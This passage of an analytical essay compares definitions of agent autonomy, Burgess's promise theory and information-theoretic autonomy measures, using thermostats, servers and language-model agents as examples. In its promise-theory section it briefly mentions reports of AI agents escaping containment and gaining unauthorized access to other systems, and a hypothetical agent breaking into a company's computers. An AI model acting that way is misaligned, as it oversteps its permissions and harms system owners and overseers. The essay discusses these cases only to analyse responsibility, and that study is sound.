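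Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, also define autonomy relative to the resources a goal requires. An agent that lacks a resource depends on whoever can provide it. For example, a server may be free to decide to archive its logs, but if it has no space left, it depends on a storage server to do so. Joining a group can therefore both reduce and increase an agent's autonomy. A server that joins a cluster may lose the choice of when to restart, but gain shared storage that lets it pursue goals it couldn't reach alone.

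### Goals of one's own

Other researchers treat autonomy as a property of the agent alone. According to Luck and d'Inverno, Luc Steels held that an autonomous system must be automatic and must also form and adapt its behaviour as it operates. He regarded traditional AI programs and most robots as merely automatic because they remain under their designers' control. The thermostat and the obedient server do not meet this definition. The language-model agent changes its plan when a tool fails, but nothing it learns while working alters its training, so whether it qualifies depends on how much adaptation Steels's definition requires.

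Stan Franklin and Art Graesser required an agent to sense and act on its environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in a way that affects what it will sense later. They counted the thermostat as an agent. It does affect what it senses later, because it heats the room and then measures the temperature. It is less clear that the agenda is its own, since someone else chose 21°C. If an agenda supplied by someone else is enough, the language-model agent meets the definition too. The obedient server, which only waits for its next command, doesn't seem to have an agenda.

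*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines autonomy by where goals come from. It divides things into nested classes of objects, agents and autonomous agents. An object is anything with features and possible actions. An agent is an object that serves a goal, even if only someone else has that goal. For example, a cup is an agent when it holds coffee for someone, but only an object when it serves nobody's purpose. An autonomous agent is an agent that generates goals from its own motivations.

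Luck and d'Inverno need the class of autonomous agents to avoid an infinite regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, goals would have no origin. A thermostat and a server are agents in this scheme, but they aren't autonomous, because their goals come from the people who use them. Luck and d'Inverno say the same of ordinary programs. Programmers are autonomous because they can change their own goals as well as a program's.

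Luck and d'Inverno's example of a machine that could be autonomous is a factory robot with three motivations, which are achievement (fitting tyres to cars), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals to do with tyres. If its battery runs low, it may replace them with the goal of recharging, and if it is close to overheating, it can generate the goal of pausing. They count the robot as autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its situation and nobody imposes them.

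The robot's hunger alone works much like a thermostat attached to a battery. The robot seems to differ from a thermostat because its motivations compete, so no single reading determines what it does next. The 1995 paper does not specify how motivations produce goals. In later work with Steve Munroe, Luck and d'Inverno give each motivation a strength that can rise and fall. An agent's hunger, for example, grows until it eats.

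Unlike Castelfranchi, Luck and d'Inverno hold that an agent either has autonomy or doesn't, regardless of context. In their account, independence comes in degrees. An agent that generates its own goal but needs help to achieve it is dependent but still autonomous. They allow engineers to use independence as a working substitute for autonomy because it can be measured. Under information-theoretic definitions, by contrast, autonomy itself is measured by degrees.

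The language-model agent would be autonomous in this sense only if it came up with goals nobody gave it, such as reorganizing the company's tests because it has a standing preference for tidy code.

### Thermostats that pass and people who fail

*Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* points out that loose definitions of autonomy count a thermostat as autonomous, while strict ones seem to exclude people. No one controls all of their actions or all of their internal state, yet nobody seriously doubts that people have some autonomy. Castelfranchi's sixth condition also seems to exclude people, because they pick up beliefs from advertising and gossip without deciding to.

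Luck and d'Inverno remark that it matters little what people call a system as long as it is robust and flexible enough for its purpose. That is enough for an engineer choosing a thermostat, but anyone commanding an agent still needs to know whether it can refuse an order.

The relational definition works better. A person can be autonomous from an employer about where to live but not about when to start work. Being unable to control their own heartbeat doesn't count against either claim. A thermostat is also autonomous under this definition, but only about one small matter.

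*Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* proposes defining an agent's autonomy for one attribute at a time, such as its ability to move. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it has several ways of using it, chooses between them in a way that its inputs don't fully determine, and can change its choice while running. Eric Sanchis, who wrote the paper, built a program that travelled between Linux machines, collected the names of the people logged in, and emailed them to its user. One component chose between a random jump and a circular tour. A second component then randomly kept that choice, replaced it with a random jump, or cancelled movement, which ended the program.

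The random component is meant to prevent anyone from reliably commanding the agent. It makes the agent unpredictable, but being unpredictable is not the same as deciding. A thermostat that chose between two heating modes at random would count as autonomous under this test, while an agent that always refused to delete the only backup would not. Randomness also doesn't guarantee causal independence, because a controller that influences the first component can still change the probability of each action.

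### Adjustable autonomy

These definitions all classify an agent permanently, or at least for one goal. But engineers often want to change how much an agent decides while it is running, an approach known as adjustable autonomy. K. Suzanne Barber and her colleagues described four levels of participation in decisions about a goal: an agent can carry out another agent's orders, decide jointly with others, plan its own actions, or plan for others as well as itself. Under this scheme, as Luck and d'Inverno explain, an agent's autonomy shrinks as more agents share the decision, and an agent with no say is "command driven". The scale runs from the obedient server up to an orchestrator that plans for its sub-agents.

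Luck and d'Inverno compare adjustable autonomy to training a new employee, whom an employer supervises closely at first and less as trust grows. A company might require its language-model agent to get approval before restarting live servers but not test servers. The company could drop this requirement after a month without mistakes and restore it after a bad restart.

*The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* lists four adjustable aspects of an agent's autonomy: how open the assigned task is, whether the agent may reopen negotiations about it, how much and in what way the human keeps control, and how strong the delegation is. A change in one can offset a change in another. "Free some disk space" gives the agent more freedom than "delete these three files", but a manager who insists on approving each deletion removes most of that freedom. Adjustment is also "bilateral": either side can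 start it. The user can narrow the task, and the agent can ask for more freedom or hand a decision back.

The main difficulty is knowing when to adjust an agent's autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno ask who should measure the agent's performance, how often, and whether the agent should decide when to give up its independence and seek help. Frequent checks by a human use up the time the agent was supposed to save. If the agent decides, the system relies on its judgment in situations where that judgment may be poor. A human may also intervene too late. The military roadmap that Omicini quotes lets people step in or change the goals of a fully autonomous vehicle, but warns of significant delays before they can.

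### Definitions for language-model agents

Recent definitions of autonomy for language-model agents mostly return to the idea of acting without intervention. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent consists of a model, extra tools and a "harness", the software that turns the model's outputs into actions. The harness can include checkpoints where a person must approve an action, so two companies can run the same model with very different amounts of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

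On a scale like this, refusing a command can make an agent less autonomous. An agent that refuses to delete the only backup and waits for a person to decide involves that person more than an agent that deletes it without asking.

João Dias Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines autonomy by authority, without regard to intervention. To count as an agent, a system must have lasting intentions, perceive its situation, weigh what matters at the moment, choose within constraints, and revise its behaviour in response to feedback. Such an agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorization to act on that person's behalf which the person can revoke, and autonomous if no one does.

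Ferreira calls the thermostat a "delegated system" because its setting counts as a very small mandate but it is not an agent. The obedient server is also a delegated system, since it never weighs what matters. A self-driving car is a delegated agent if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives alone. The language-model agent is also a delegated agent as long as the company can revoke its authorization, even if it refuses an instruction.

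| Definition | What it requires | Thermostat | Obedient server | Language-model agent that sometimes refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings | No direct intervention, some control over actions and state | Yes | Between commands | Yes, when unattended |
| Agents contrasted with objects | Deciding whether to act on a request | No | No | Yes |
| Castelfranchi | Own goals, protected by filters on beliefs and goals | No | No | Partly |
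| Steels | Adapting behaviour while operating | No | No | Arguably |
| Franklin and Graesser | Pursuing its own agenda | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if a given agenda counts |
| Luck and d'Inverno | Generating goals from motivations | No | No | Only if it generates goals |
| *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Deciding and acting without approval, by degrees | High | Low if a person sends each command | Depends on its checkpoints |
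| *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* | No one holding a revocable mandate | No | No | No, while someone holds one |

The ability to refuse commands counts toward the language-model agent's autonomy under only two of these definitions, Castelfranchi's and the one that contrasts agents with objects. Under most of the others, the agent's classification would be the same if it obeyed every command.

Ferreira's definition has the least to do with what an agent will do. Under it, an agent whose owner can switch it off at any moment may still be autonomous, because the power to shut an agent down is not a mandate over its behaviour. This makes the definition useful for assigning responsibility, which falls on whoever holds the mandate, or on the owner when no one does. But a controller cannot use it to predict whether the next command will work, and promise theory starts by assuming that no command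 can be relied on to work.

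## Promise theory: treating every agent as beyond command

Promise theory describes systems in which no agent can make another agent do anything. In this theory, even a server that carries out every order does so because it has promised to accept orders. Mark Burgess, a physicist who moved into computing, began developing the theory in 2004 as a model for CFEngine, the configuration tool he had written. He has since applied it to companies, living cells and AI agents.

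### From CFEngine to a founding rule

CFEngine dates from 1993 and follows the pull design, in which each machine repairs itself. The alternative was for administrators to send one-off fixes remotely, without knowing the machine's condition in detail. Burgess (2026) recalls in the review *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* that researchers relied on control theory and logics of obligation, which led to unrealistic models of remote command. CFEngine's agents had to deal with whatever they found on their own machines, so Burgess wanted a theory that started from the individual agent.

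*An Approach to Understanding Policy Based on Autonomy and Voluntary Cooperation* (Burgess, 2005) starts from the requirement that no agent can force another to accept or send information, alter its state or change its behaviour. Burgess gives the example of privately owned devices moving around a shopping mall, where nobody has authority over all of them. An agent that tries to change another's state from outside could be said to be attacking it.

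The theory's founding rule is "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." A company can promise to publish a settings file, for example, but it can't promise that server 12 will apply the file, because only server 12 controls that.

Burgess treats the causal independence of agents as an axiom, not an empirical finding, in order to expose hidden assumptions. A model that assumes every machine follows the policy can't show where a machine might not follow it. If a model starts with no influence between agents, the modeler has to specify every channel through which one agent affects another. Burgess admits that this makes some of the work harder, because the modeler has to add explicitly all the cooperation that other models assume.

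Agents give up their independence only by accepting particular inputs from particular senders. In his 2020 paper on information and causality, Burgess writes that if the receiver accepts nothing, the mutual information between the two agents is zero, meaning that the state of one reveals nothing about the state of the other. The claim holds for influence passing from sender to receiver, but not for statistical dependence in general, since two servers running the same code can fail in the same way even if neither accepts anything from the other. To represent this, the model needs a third agent, the programmer, whose code both servers accepted.

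In *Quantitative Promise Theory* (June 2026), Burgess presents the axiom as a break with earlier research, contrasting his agents with the "centrally controlled machines" of the multi-agent tradition. This is unfair to much of that tradition. Wooldridge and Jennings had already ruled out direct intervention in 1995, and contractors in the Contract Net could refuse work in 1980. The description better fits early distributed AI, with its benevolent agents and central planners, and the network-management tools that the 2005 paper criticized for not explicitly taking agents' autonomy into account. Burgess's contribution was to apply the existing idea of refusal to every part of a system, however simple, and to require acceptance to be written down.

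### Offers, acceptances and conditions

A promise is an agent's statement of how it intends to behave. The agent doesn't need a mind to make one. In *A static Theory of Promises*, Bergstra and Burgess (2008) give the example of a resistor whose coloured bands promise a resistance of 500 ohms, within 5%.

Every promise has a promiser, a recipient and a body. The body states what kind of behaviour the promise concerns and how much of it to expect, such as "database access, in under 10 milliseconds". Burgess draws a promise as an arrow with the body written above it. On one line, an offer and its acceptance look like this:

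- company → server: +*b*
- server → company: −*b′*

The plus sign marks a promise to give something, and the minus sign marks a promise to accept something. The company influences the server only if both promises are kept, and then only within the overlap *b* ∩ *b′*. If the company offers settings for the login program, remote access and the firewall, but the server accepts only firewall settings, the company can influence only the firewall.

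Conditional promises need more support. The 2005 paper describes a database that promises data to a web server within 5 milliseconds, and a web server that promises pages to a client within 10. Together these look like a working service, but nothing in them says that the web server will use the database. In the later versions of the theory, the full set is:

1. database → web server: +data
2. web server → database: −data
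3. web server → client: +pages | data
4. web server → client: −data

The vertical bar means "if", so the third line promises pages if the data arrives. The client learns from the fourth line that the web server has agreed to use the data. Burgess counts the conditional promise as having no force without that information, because the client can't tell whether anyone has arranged for the condition to be met. If the client is going to use the pages, it also has to promise to accept them.

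An imposition is an attempt to induce behaviour in an agent that has not promised to accept it. Impositions range from hints to orders. Burgess compares them to throwing a ball to someone without arranging it first. In his example from internet protocols, TCP, which sets up a connection before sending data and confirms that the data has arrived, works by promises, while UDP, which just sends the data, works by imposition.

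The 2005 paper assumed for simplicity that agents always keep their promises, but later work drops this assumption. Each agent that knows of a promise makes its own assessment of whether the promiser kept it. O'Reilly's *Promises and Impositions*, a chapter from Burgess's popular book on the subject, gives an example in which Alice promises Bob that she has paid him. Carol saw Alice make the transfer and judges the promise kept, while Bob can't judge until he checks his account. The theory has no central authority to settle such differences, and it treats a monitoring service as another agent with its own limited view.

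Burgess also argues that agents must look unpredictable to one another even if each works deterministically inside. According to the sampling theorem, a receiver has to check a signal at least twice as often as its fastest variation to miss nothing, and two agents can't each be twice as fast as the other. A server that fetches its file once an hour will miss any version that the company publishes and replaces between fetches. But the company could keep every version in a queue until the server has read it. The server would then get every version, although it might get some late, so the sampling argument doesn't show that every agent system must lose messages.

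### The hundred servers in both notations

The notation can describe both ways of managing the company's 100 servers. With a double arrow for an imposition, the commands to server *i* are:

- controller ⇒ server *i*: +remove the login program
- controller ⇒ server *i*: +close remote access to the administrator account
- controller ⇒ server *i*: +close all ports but two

For the version with promises, let *F* be the published settings file, and suppose that an auditor relies on the result:

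1. company → server *i*: +*F*
2. server *i* → company: −*F*, if the company has signed it
3. server *i* → auditor: +(settings match *F*) | *F*
4. server *i* → auditor: −*F*
5. auditor → server *i*: −(settings match *F*)

The whole system takes 500 promises, compared with 300 commands. The extra promises show where the company's influence could stop. If server 12 has never promised to accept the file, line 2 is missing for that server, and the auditor has no reason to expect its ports to be closed. The list of commands is the same whether or not server 12 accepts the file.

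Each server has made promises only about its own settings, so no one has promised that all 100 will match at a given moment. They won't match just after the company changes the file, because they fetch it at different times.

The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because real push servers also agree to something when they admit the controller's connection. Bergstra and Burgess (2014), in *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals*, say that impositions are most plausible when the target has promised in advance to accept a large enough class of them. Adding the line "server *i* → controller: −commands" makes the push design as explicit as the pull design. Writing down the acceptance is what helps, and the designer can do that without giving up commands.

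Burgess also prefers promises because they describe a result, while commands usually describe steps. CFEngine's repairs are designed to bring a machine from any starting state *q* to the promised state *q\** and then leave it there. If π is the repair, then π(*q*) = *q\** and π(*q\**) = *q\**. The promised state is a fixed point of the repair, so running the repair again changes nothing. By contrast, a command to add a line blocking port 23 to a settings file would, if repeated every five minutes, add 288 copies of the line in a day.

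But a command can also name a result, such as "Make sure port 23 is closed", which is safe to repeat no matter who sends it. A central controller could get the same benefit by sending only such commands.

Burgess considers fixed points the only plausible safeguard for AI agents with safety-critical goals, and recommends programming such agents to die. Both measures control agents through their design, and promise theory relies heavily on this kind of control.

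### Machines that cannot refuse

The axiom that no agent can be commanded is hardest to believe for simple machines. *Program Promises* (Aredo, Burgess and Hagen, 2007) applies it to the objects, functions and data inside a computer program, and describes agents as "completely impenetrable to outside influence". But an object's method normally runs whenever other code calls it.

In the June paper, Burgess answers that simple agents have little capacity to make decisions, so the theory can assume that they accept all inputs in the same way, as far as they are able. On this view, a method that always runs when called has made an unlimited promise to accept calls.

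A better reply is that independence is a property of each promise rather than of the whole agent. It works well for machines that obey in some matters and not in others.

Promise theory is less useful for a method that has only one behaviour and no way to withhold it. The notation uses the same −*b* for a server that could withdraw its acceptance tomorrow and for a valve that opens whenever the current is on. The promise doesn't show whether an agent can refuse, so anyone who needs to know has to look inside the agent, or at least test it.

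It is also unclear who makes a valve's promises. Bergstra and Burgess suggest imagining an intelligent agent that promises on the valve's behalf, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that no agent may promise on behalf of another. They leave for future work a definition that covers every kind of promiser. In his April paper, Burgess accepts that a simple machine's intent stands in for some human's intent, but he finds this way of speaking cumbersome because a door handle still promises to open the door long after its inventor has gone.

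Language models fall somewhere between valves and people. Burgess says that prompts are clearly commands on some level, but that they leave so much open to interpretation that nobody can predict the response precisely. He sees a prompt as setting vague limits on what to expect from a model that already has its own dispositions. That description was fair for models that often ignored the higher-ranked instruction, but it fits the newest models less well because they follow such instructions almost every time.

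A person with physical access to a server can also overwrite its disk, whatever the server's software has agreed to. Promise theory can describe this by treating the disk as an agent that accepts whatever the hardware writes to it. An analyst who divides a system finely enough can always find some part that accepted the influence, so no example can refute the axiom. The axiom therefore works as a rule for modelling systems, but it cannot be used to predict which machines can resist their operators.

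### Following a leader

If no agent can command another, any hierarchy has to arise from the agents' own promises. To guarantee that all agents in a group behave the same way, the 2005 paper requires each one to promise every other that it will cooperate. For 100 servers, that is 9,900 promises. If the servers all promise to follow one source instead, 100 offers from the source and 100 acceptances from the servers are enough.

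Burgess explains leadership roughly as follows. A leader gives followers a single standard to align with, and they give up part of their autonomy by promising to accept it. The leader can be a person, a published rule or even a compass direction. Central command is then one pattern of promises among others. Bergstra and Burgess consider it a strength of the method that it can map a control problem in the same way whether or not the system is centralized. Promise theory therefore isn't, by itself, an argument for decentralization.

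Burgess extends the account to armies, which he describes as a consensus to follow orders voluntarily. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (August 2026), he says that subordination requires mutual consent, "even under threat of force". Soldiers do sometimes refuse orders, and a general who forgets this may plan badly. But if a conscript who obeys at gunpoint is cooperating voluntarily, the word "voluntary" no longer separates free agents from coerced ones. In promise theory it means only that the last step before the action took place inside the agent.

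Arrangements without a trusted leader can need a great many promises. Burgess works through the case of a shop that sends a customer a book by courier. Four offers are involved, and each needs an acceptance:

- The shop promises the customer the book, provided the courier delivers it.
- The shop promises the courier to hand over the book.
- The courier promises the shop to deliver it.
- The courier promises the customer to deliver whatever the shop hands over.

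Each further courier in the chain adds three offers: one to hand the book on, one back up the chain to deliver it, and one to the customer. A chain with *N* couriers therefore has 3*N* + 1 offers. Burgess states that the cost of fully promised delivery grows as *N*², but his own chain of three couriers has 10 offers, which fits the linear formula. The total length of the promises does grow as *N*², because each of the *N* + 1 suppliers makes the customer a promise that mentions all the other suppliers.

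The number of promises itself grows as *N*² once the parties stop trusting each other to pass on information. In the chain, the shop knows about the second courier only through the first, who could misreport what the second has promised. To remove that risk, each of the *N* + 2 parties has to promise every other party directly that it will play its part, which takes (*N* + 2)(*N* + 1) promises. With ten couriers, that is 132 offers, compared with 31 in the chain. Burgess notes that people often choose to trust one another because checking everything would take too much effort. This growth also helps to explain why organisations appoint controllers. A hub that everyone trusts replaces most of the promises, although the whole system then depends on it.

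### The Downstream Principle

Burgess calls an agent that receives something "downstream" of the agent that offers it. His Downstream Principle is that the receiver ultimately decides the outcome. A thrower can't make someone catch a ball, because the catcher may be unable to catch it or may choose to let it drop.

The formalism gives less support to this principle than Burgess suggests. Influence is limited to the overlap between what is offered and what is accepted, and either side can reduce that overlap to nothing. A receiver can refuse any offer, but it can't obtain what nobody offers. It has more power than the supplier only when it can switch to another supplier, and the formula for the overlap doesn't include whether one exists.

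Burgess concludes from the principle that if a supplier fails, the receiver has only its own policy to blame, since it could have arranged a second supplier or planned for the failure. He thinks blaming a chatbot for a bad answer makes no more sense than blaming a newspaper for bad news.

The August paper applies promise theory to AI agents, after reports that some had escaped containment and gained unauthorized access to other systems. It distinguishes the language model from the "agent", Burgess's term for the software that sends the model requests and acts on its replies. The agent sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model returns text, which may recommend using a tool. The agent decides whether to act on the recommendation, the tool decides whether to grant access, and the agent decides whether to accept the result before starting the next round.

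At each handover, responsibility falls on the receiver. The model's provider is responsible for accepting the prompt, the agent for acting on the reply, even if the reply was inappropriate, and the tool's configuration for letting the agent in. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for choosing to use the service.

Much of this is sensible as engineering advice. The software that turns a model's text into actions is a good place for a check, and an operator who assumes that every supplier will sometimes fail will build a sturdier system.

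It is much weaker as a way of assigning fault, especially where there is only one supplier. Suppose a clinic loses its internet connection for a day because the town's only provider was careless. Burgess defines the clinic's causal responsibility by its freedom to get the service elsewhere. The clinic has no such freedom, so under this definition it seems not to be responsible. But he also says that a client is always responsible for its own use of a service, because nobody forced it to use one, and that an agent with no alternative has in effect promised away its independence.

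Burgess could reply that the clinic should have kept paper records for such a day, and that he is talking about causes, not guilt. He treats moral responsibility as a separate human judgement that the theory can't formalize. This reply is reasonable, but if he makes it, he can no longer claim that the receiver has only itself to blame, because the provider could have prevented the failure even though the clinic could have reduced the damage.

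The principle also fits poorly when the injured party never agreed to anything. Few people would hold a company responsible when an AI agent breaks into its computers, even though the company is downstream of the agent's requests and its access controls let the agent in. The August paper avoids blaming the company by adding other rules. The agent has to clean up any mess involving third parties, providers remain responsible for serious bugs, and negligence by any party can change how blame is divided. These exceptions largely decide the difficult cases, and they resemble the ordinary law that Burgess hopes to clarify.

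### Obligations and commitments

Most earlier theories of policy used obligations, which are rules for what an agent must do. Bergstra and Burgess think promises are a better foundation, mainly because promises are local. The agent that makes a promise has the information and control needed to keep it, and can see whether it conflicts with its other promises. Obligations may come from many sources that don't know about each other, and the agent can't resolve a conflict without going back to all the sources.

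In the O'Reilly chapter's example, an American mother and an English father each tell their child how to pronounce "tomato". The parents may not know they disagree, and the child can't change what either of them wants. But she can instead promise her mother one pronunciation and her father the other.

The example works because the two demands concern different listeners. If the mother wants the child home by eight and the father wants her to stay at her grandmother's until nine, the child can promise only one of them what they want. Her promise usefully shows everyone which demand she won't meet, but one parent will still be disappointed.

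Bergstra and Burgess also argue that a lawmaker who imposes an obligation can't know whether anyone has decided to comply, and would do better to get a promise. They add that computers can't feel a moral duty, so reducing their promises to obligations explains little, and that some promises, such as a promise that the cat has already been fed, don't fit the pattern of an obligation to do something.

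They concede that promises can create obligations, and that some promises make no sense without them, such as a witness's promise to tell the truth in court. They also say they can't properly define obligation, so they are comparing a carefully defined concept with an undefined one. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, whose work they discuss, held that any promise leads to an obligation to keep it, backed by the threat of retaliation. People who rely on a promise often want this obligation, so that they not only know what the promiser intends but also have a claim if it doesn't happen.

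The concept closest to a promise in multi-agent research is the commitment, as Munindar Singh and others use the word. A commitment is a relation in which a debtor owes a creditor some result, often on condition that something else happens first. If server 40 agrees to compress an archive once the manager sends it, Singh would describe a conditional commitment from the server to the manager. Burgess would write a conditional promise, with a second promise to accept the archive. Both descriptions name the parties, the result and the condition.

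Commitments and promises differ in what follows if the server fails. If it had made a commitment, it has wronged the manager by the standards of their system. If it had made a promise, the manager makes its own assessment, trusts the server less and perhaps takes its next archive elsewhere. Promise theory is more realistic where no one can enforce anything, but where there is a contract or a regulator, commitments capture the wrong done to the manager, which promises leave out.

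Bergstra and Burgess distinguish promises from commitments by defining a commitment as a private decision in favour of an intention, which becomes a promise only when the agent makes it known. That is a reasonable use of the word, but Singh's commitments are public from the start and closer to a promise combined with the obligation it creates.

### Whether the theory predicts anything

Burgess's descriptions of promise theory vary in ambition. The O'Reilly chapter calls it a language for describing and discussing cooperation, not a solution to anything specific. *Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory* (2022), a page on his website, claims more, listing several predictions in answer to the question of whether the theory is "not even wrong".

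One claim is that systems work only when there is both an offer and an acceptance. This claim follows directly from the axiom, and no observation could count against it, because an analyst can always find an acceptance somewhere in a system that works.

A bolder prediction is that an agent has at best a 50% chance of honouring an imposition within the expected time, while the chance for promises may rise to 100%. The 50% limit looks false. Burgess classes UDP as imposition, yet most UDP packets on a healthy network arrive. The language models in the tests described earlier also obeyed the system message, on average, in far more than half of its conflicts with the user.

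A defender could answer that these are not bare impositions, because a program that listens for UDP packets has promised to accept them, and developers train their models to accept commands. But then any command that usually works was accepted in advance, and the prediction covers only the commands that fail. The figure of 50% also doesn't follow from the formalism, in which a command that nobody accepts has no influence. Burgess's April paper mentions 50-50, but as the guess a simple agent might start from when it knows nothing about another's reliability, not as a measured rate of compliance.

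The April paper also has a formula for how closely one agent should watch another. Let Δ*V* be the amount by which a supplier's trustworthiness falls short of what the receiver needs, let *r* be the risk the receiver is willing to bear, and let *v* be how often it checks. Then

Δ*V* = ½ρ*v*² + *r*,

where ρ is a constant that depends on how involved the receiver is. If the receiver accepts no risk, a shortfall four times as large makes it check twice as often. This could be tested, for example by recording how often managers inspect suppliers with different records. But Burgess gets the formula from an analogy with kinetic energy and leaves the units arbitrary, so a test would first have to find a way of measuring trust and ρ. He has also published a model with Robin Dunbar, who is known for his work on the size of human groups, that uses trust to predict group sizes. That is a prediction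 in the ordinary sense, although it depends on assumptions about trust that the founding rule doesn't supply.

The June paper is an attempt to make the theory more quantitative. One result is that a chain of conditional promises takes at least as long as its slowest step and at most as long as all the steps added together. If a server needs 2 seconds to fetch a file, 1 to check it and 5 to apply it, the whole job takes between 5 and 8 seconds. The same limits would apply to a chain of commands. Burgess acknowledges that a meaningful calculation requires knowing how each agent assesses what it receives, which is usually hidden inside the agent, and calls this a major obstacle.

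The notation has worked better for finding gaps in a design. Aredo and colleagues consider a bank whose employees, some of whom are also customers, can make privileged changes to customers' accounts. A natural diagram in UML, the standard language for drawing software designs, lets those employees alter their own accounts. Writing the design as promises makes the programmer state what each account will accept, and the obvious rule is to accept privileged changes only from an employee who doesn't own the account. Aredo and colleagues admit that reorganizing the UML diagram would also fix the problem, so the benefit of using promises is that the programmer has to think about acceptance.

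CFEngine's success is weaker evidence for promise theory than it may seem. According to the FAQ page, Facebook and LinkedIn built their data centres with CFEngine, which suggests that self-maintaining agents can work on a very large scale. But CFEngine is eleven years older than promise theory. Its record supports the software's design, which could be explained just as well in terms of fixed points and regular repairs.

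Burgess and a few collaborators wrote most of the literature on promise theory, including the main textbook, Bergstra and Burgess's *Promise Theory* (2019). In the August paper, Burgess says that the theory had little impact until the recent interest in AI agents, and he attributes the limited impact to a culture of "Command, Control, and Obligation" in law and computing. A simpler explanation may be that access rules and interface specifications already give the engineers who write them most of what the notation offers.

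Promise theory is most useful before a system exists, when a designer can still ask who has agreed to what. The theory assumes that agents start out independent, but once the system is running, finding out how independent they still are requires measuring what they do.

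## Autonomy as a quantity that can be measured

A server can be independent in some behaviours and not in others, and it may obey a restart command only when it is idle. The labels "autonomous" and "commanded" are each too simple for such a server. Some researchers therefore treat "determined from within" as a matter of degree and try to measure it. Much of their work builds on Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008). *Autonomy: an information theoretic perspective* proposes measuring how much information an agent's previous state carries about its next state, for an observer who already knows what the environment has done.

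### Entropy and what an observer still doesn't know

The entropy of a variable, written H, is an observer's uncertainty about its value, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2, and a coin with two heads has 0. If the possible values have probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, the entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

The conditional entropy H(*X* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Z*. Learning another variable *Y* may reduce it further, and that reduction is the conditional mutual information between *X* and *Y* given *Z*.

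For an agent, let *Vₜ* be its state at step *t*, and let *E* be the record of what its environment has done up to then. The measure is

*A* = H(*Vₜ* | *E*) − H(*Vₜ* | *Vₜ₋₁*, *E*).

The first term is the uncertainty of someone who has watched only the environment, and the second is that of someone who has also seen the agent's previous state. If seeing that state doesn't change the uncertainty, *A* is 0.

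### Four agents with one bit each

In one example, each of four agents has a state of 0 or 1. At each step, each agent receives a random command bit and moves to its next state. The starting states are random, and the observer doesn't know them.

- The copier takes the command as its next state.
- The flipper ignores the command and reverses its own state.
- The coin-tosser ignores both and picks its next state at random.
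- The exclusive-or agent moves to 1 if its state and the command differ, and to 0 if they are the same.

| Agent | Uncertainty after seeing the commands | Uncertainty after also seeing the previous state | *A* | Does changing the command change the next state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | Always |
| Flipper | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Never |
| Coin-tosser | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | Never |
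| Exclusive-or | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Always |

The copier and the flipper get the scores one would expect. The coin-tosser is strictly causally independent of its commands, but it scores 0 because its state doesn't influence what it does next. That score seems right. Farnsworth (2018) argues in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* that an action caused by a random event can't properly be attributed to the agent in which the event occurred.

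Intermediate scores are also possible. If the observer's record contains only the latest command, an agent that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to copy the command or flip its own state scores about 0.31 bits.

### When state and command act jointly

The exclusive-or agent scores as high as the flipper, although its command affects its next state at every step. That state depends on two things together, and an observer who knows only one of them learns nothing about it. Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge that their measure works well only when the agent and its environment don't interact in this way and the agent can't influence the environment.

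The score is 1 bit whether or not the controller can read the exclusive-or agent's state, but the commands give more control when it can. A controller that can read the state can make the agent do anything, by sending 1 to change the state and 0 to keep it. If it can't read the state, it still affects every step but can't choose the result.

For agents that fully control their environment, Bertschinger and colleagues suggest leaving the environment's record out and using

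*A\** = H(*Vₜ*) − H(*Vₜ* | *Vₜ₋₁*).

The flipper still scores 1 bit on *A\**, but the exclusive-or agent scores 0, because its previous state alone gives no information about its next one.

Partial information decomposition, a later technique, shows how the two measures differ. It splits the information about the next state into a part that only the agent's state provides, a part that only the environment provides, a shared part that either provides, and a synergistic part that requires both. *A* is the agent's unique part plus the synergistic part, and *A\** is the agent's unique part plus the shared part. The exclusive-or agent's single bit is entirely synergistic. Researchers have proposed many formulas for the split but haven't agreed on one.

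### Setting states instead of observing them

Observation can also mislead when the controller reacts to the agent. Suppose one controller watches a flipper and always sends the bit the flipper is about to adopt, while another watches a copier and always sends the opposite of the copier's current state. In both logs, the state alternates between 0 and 1 and always matches the command before it. Since the commands predict every state, *A* is 0 for both agents, and *A\** is 1 bit for both.

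Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of the measure for such cases. An experimenter sets the agent's state independently of the command, rather than just observing which states occur, and checks how much the next state depends on it. The flipper then scores 1 bit and the copier 0. The exclusive-or agent still scores 1 bit, because intervening can't separate the contributions of two causes that work only together.

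A related idea is informational closure, which concerns the flow of information from the environment into the agent. If *C* is the latest command, the flow is

*J* = H(*Vₜ* | *Vₜ₋₁*) − H(*Vₜ* | *Vₜ₋₁*, *C*).

An agent is informationally closed when *J* is 0, meaning that an observer who knows the agent's current state can't predict its next state any better by also knowing the command. With random commands, the flipper and the coin-tosser are closed, while the copier and the exclusive-or agent each take in 1 bit per step.

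An agent can be closed even if it is obedient. The copier whose controller always sends the opposite bit is closed, since its state predicts the next command. A server that obeys the same command at two every morning could also look closed for years. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, point out that closure doesn't require causal independence, only that the agent's state predicts whatever influence the environment has.

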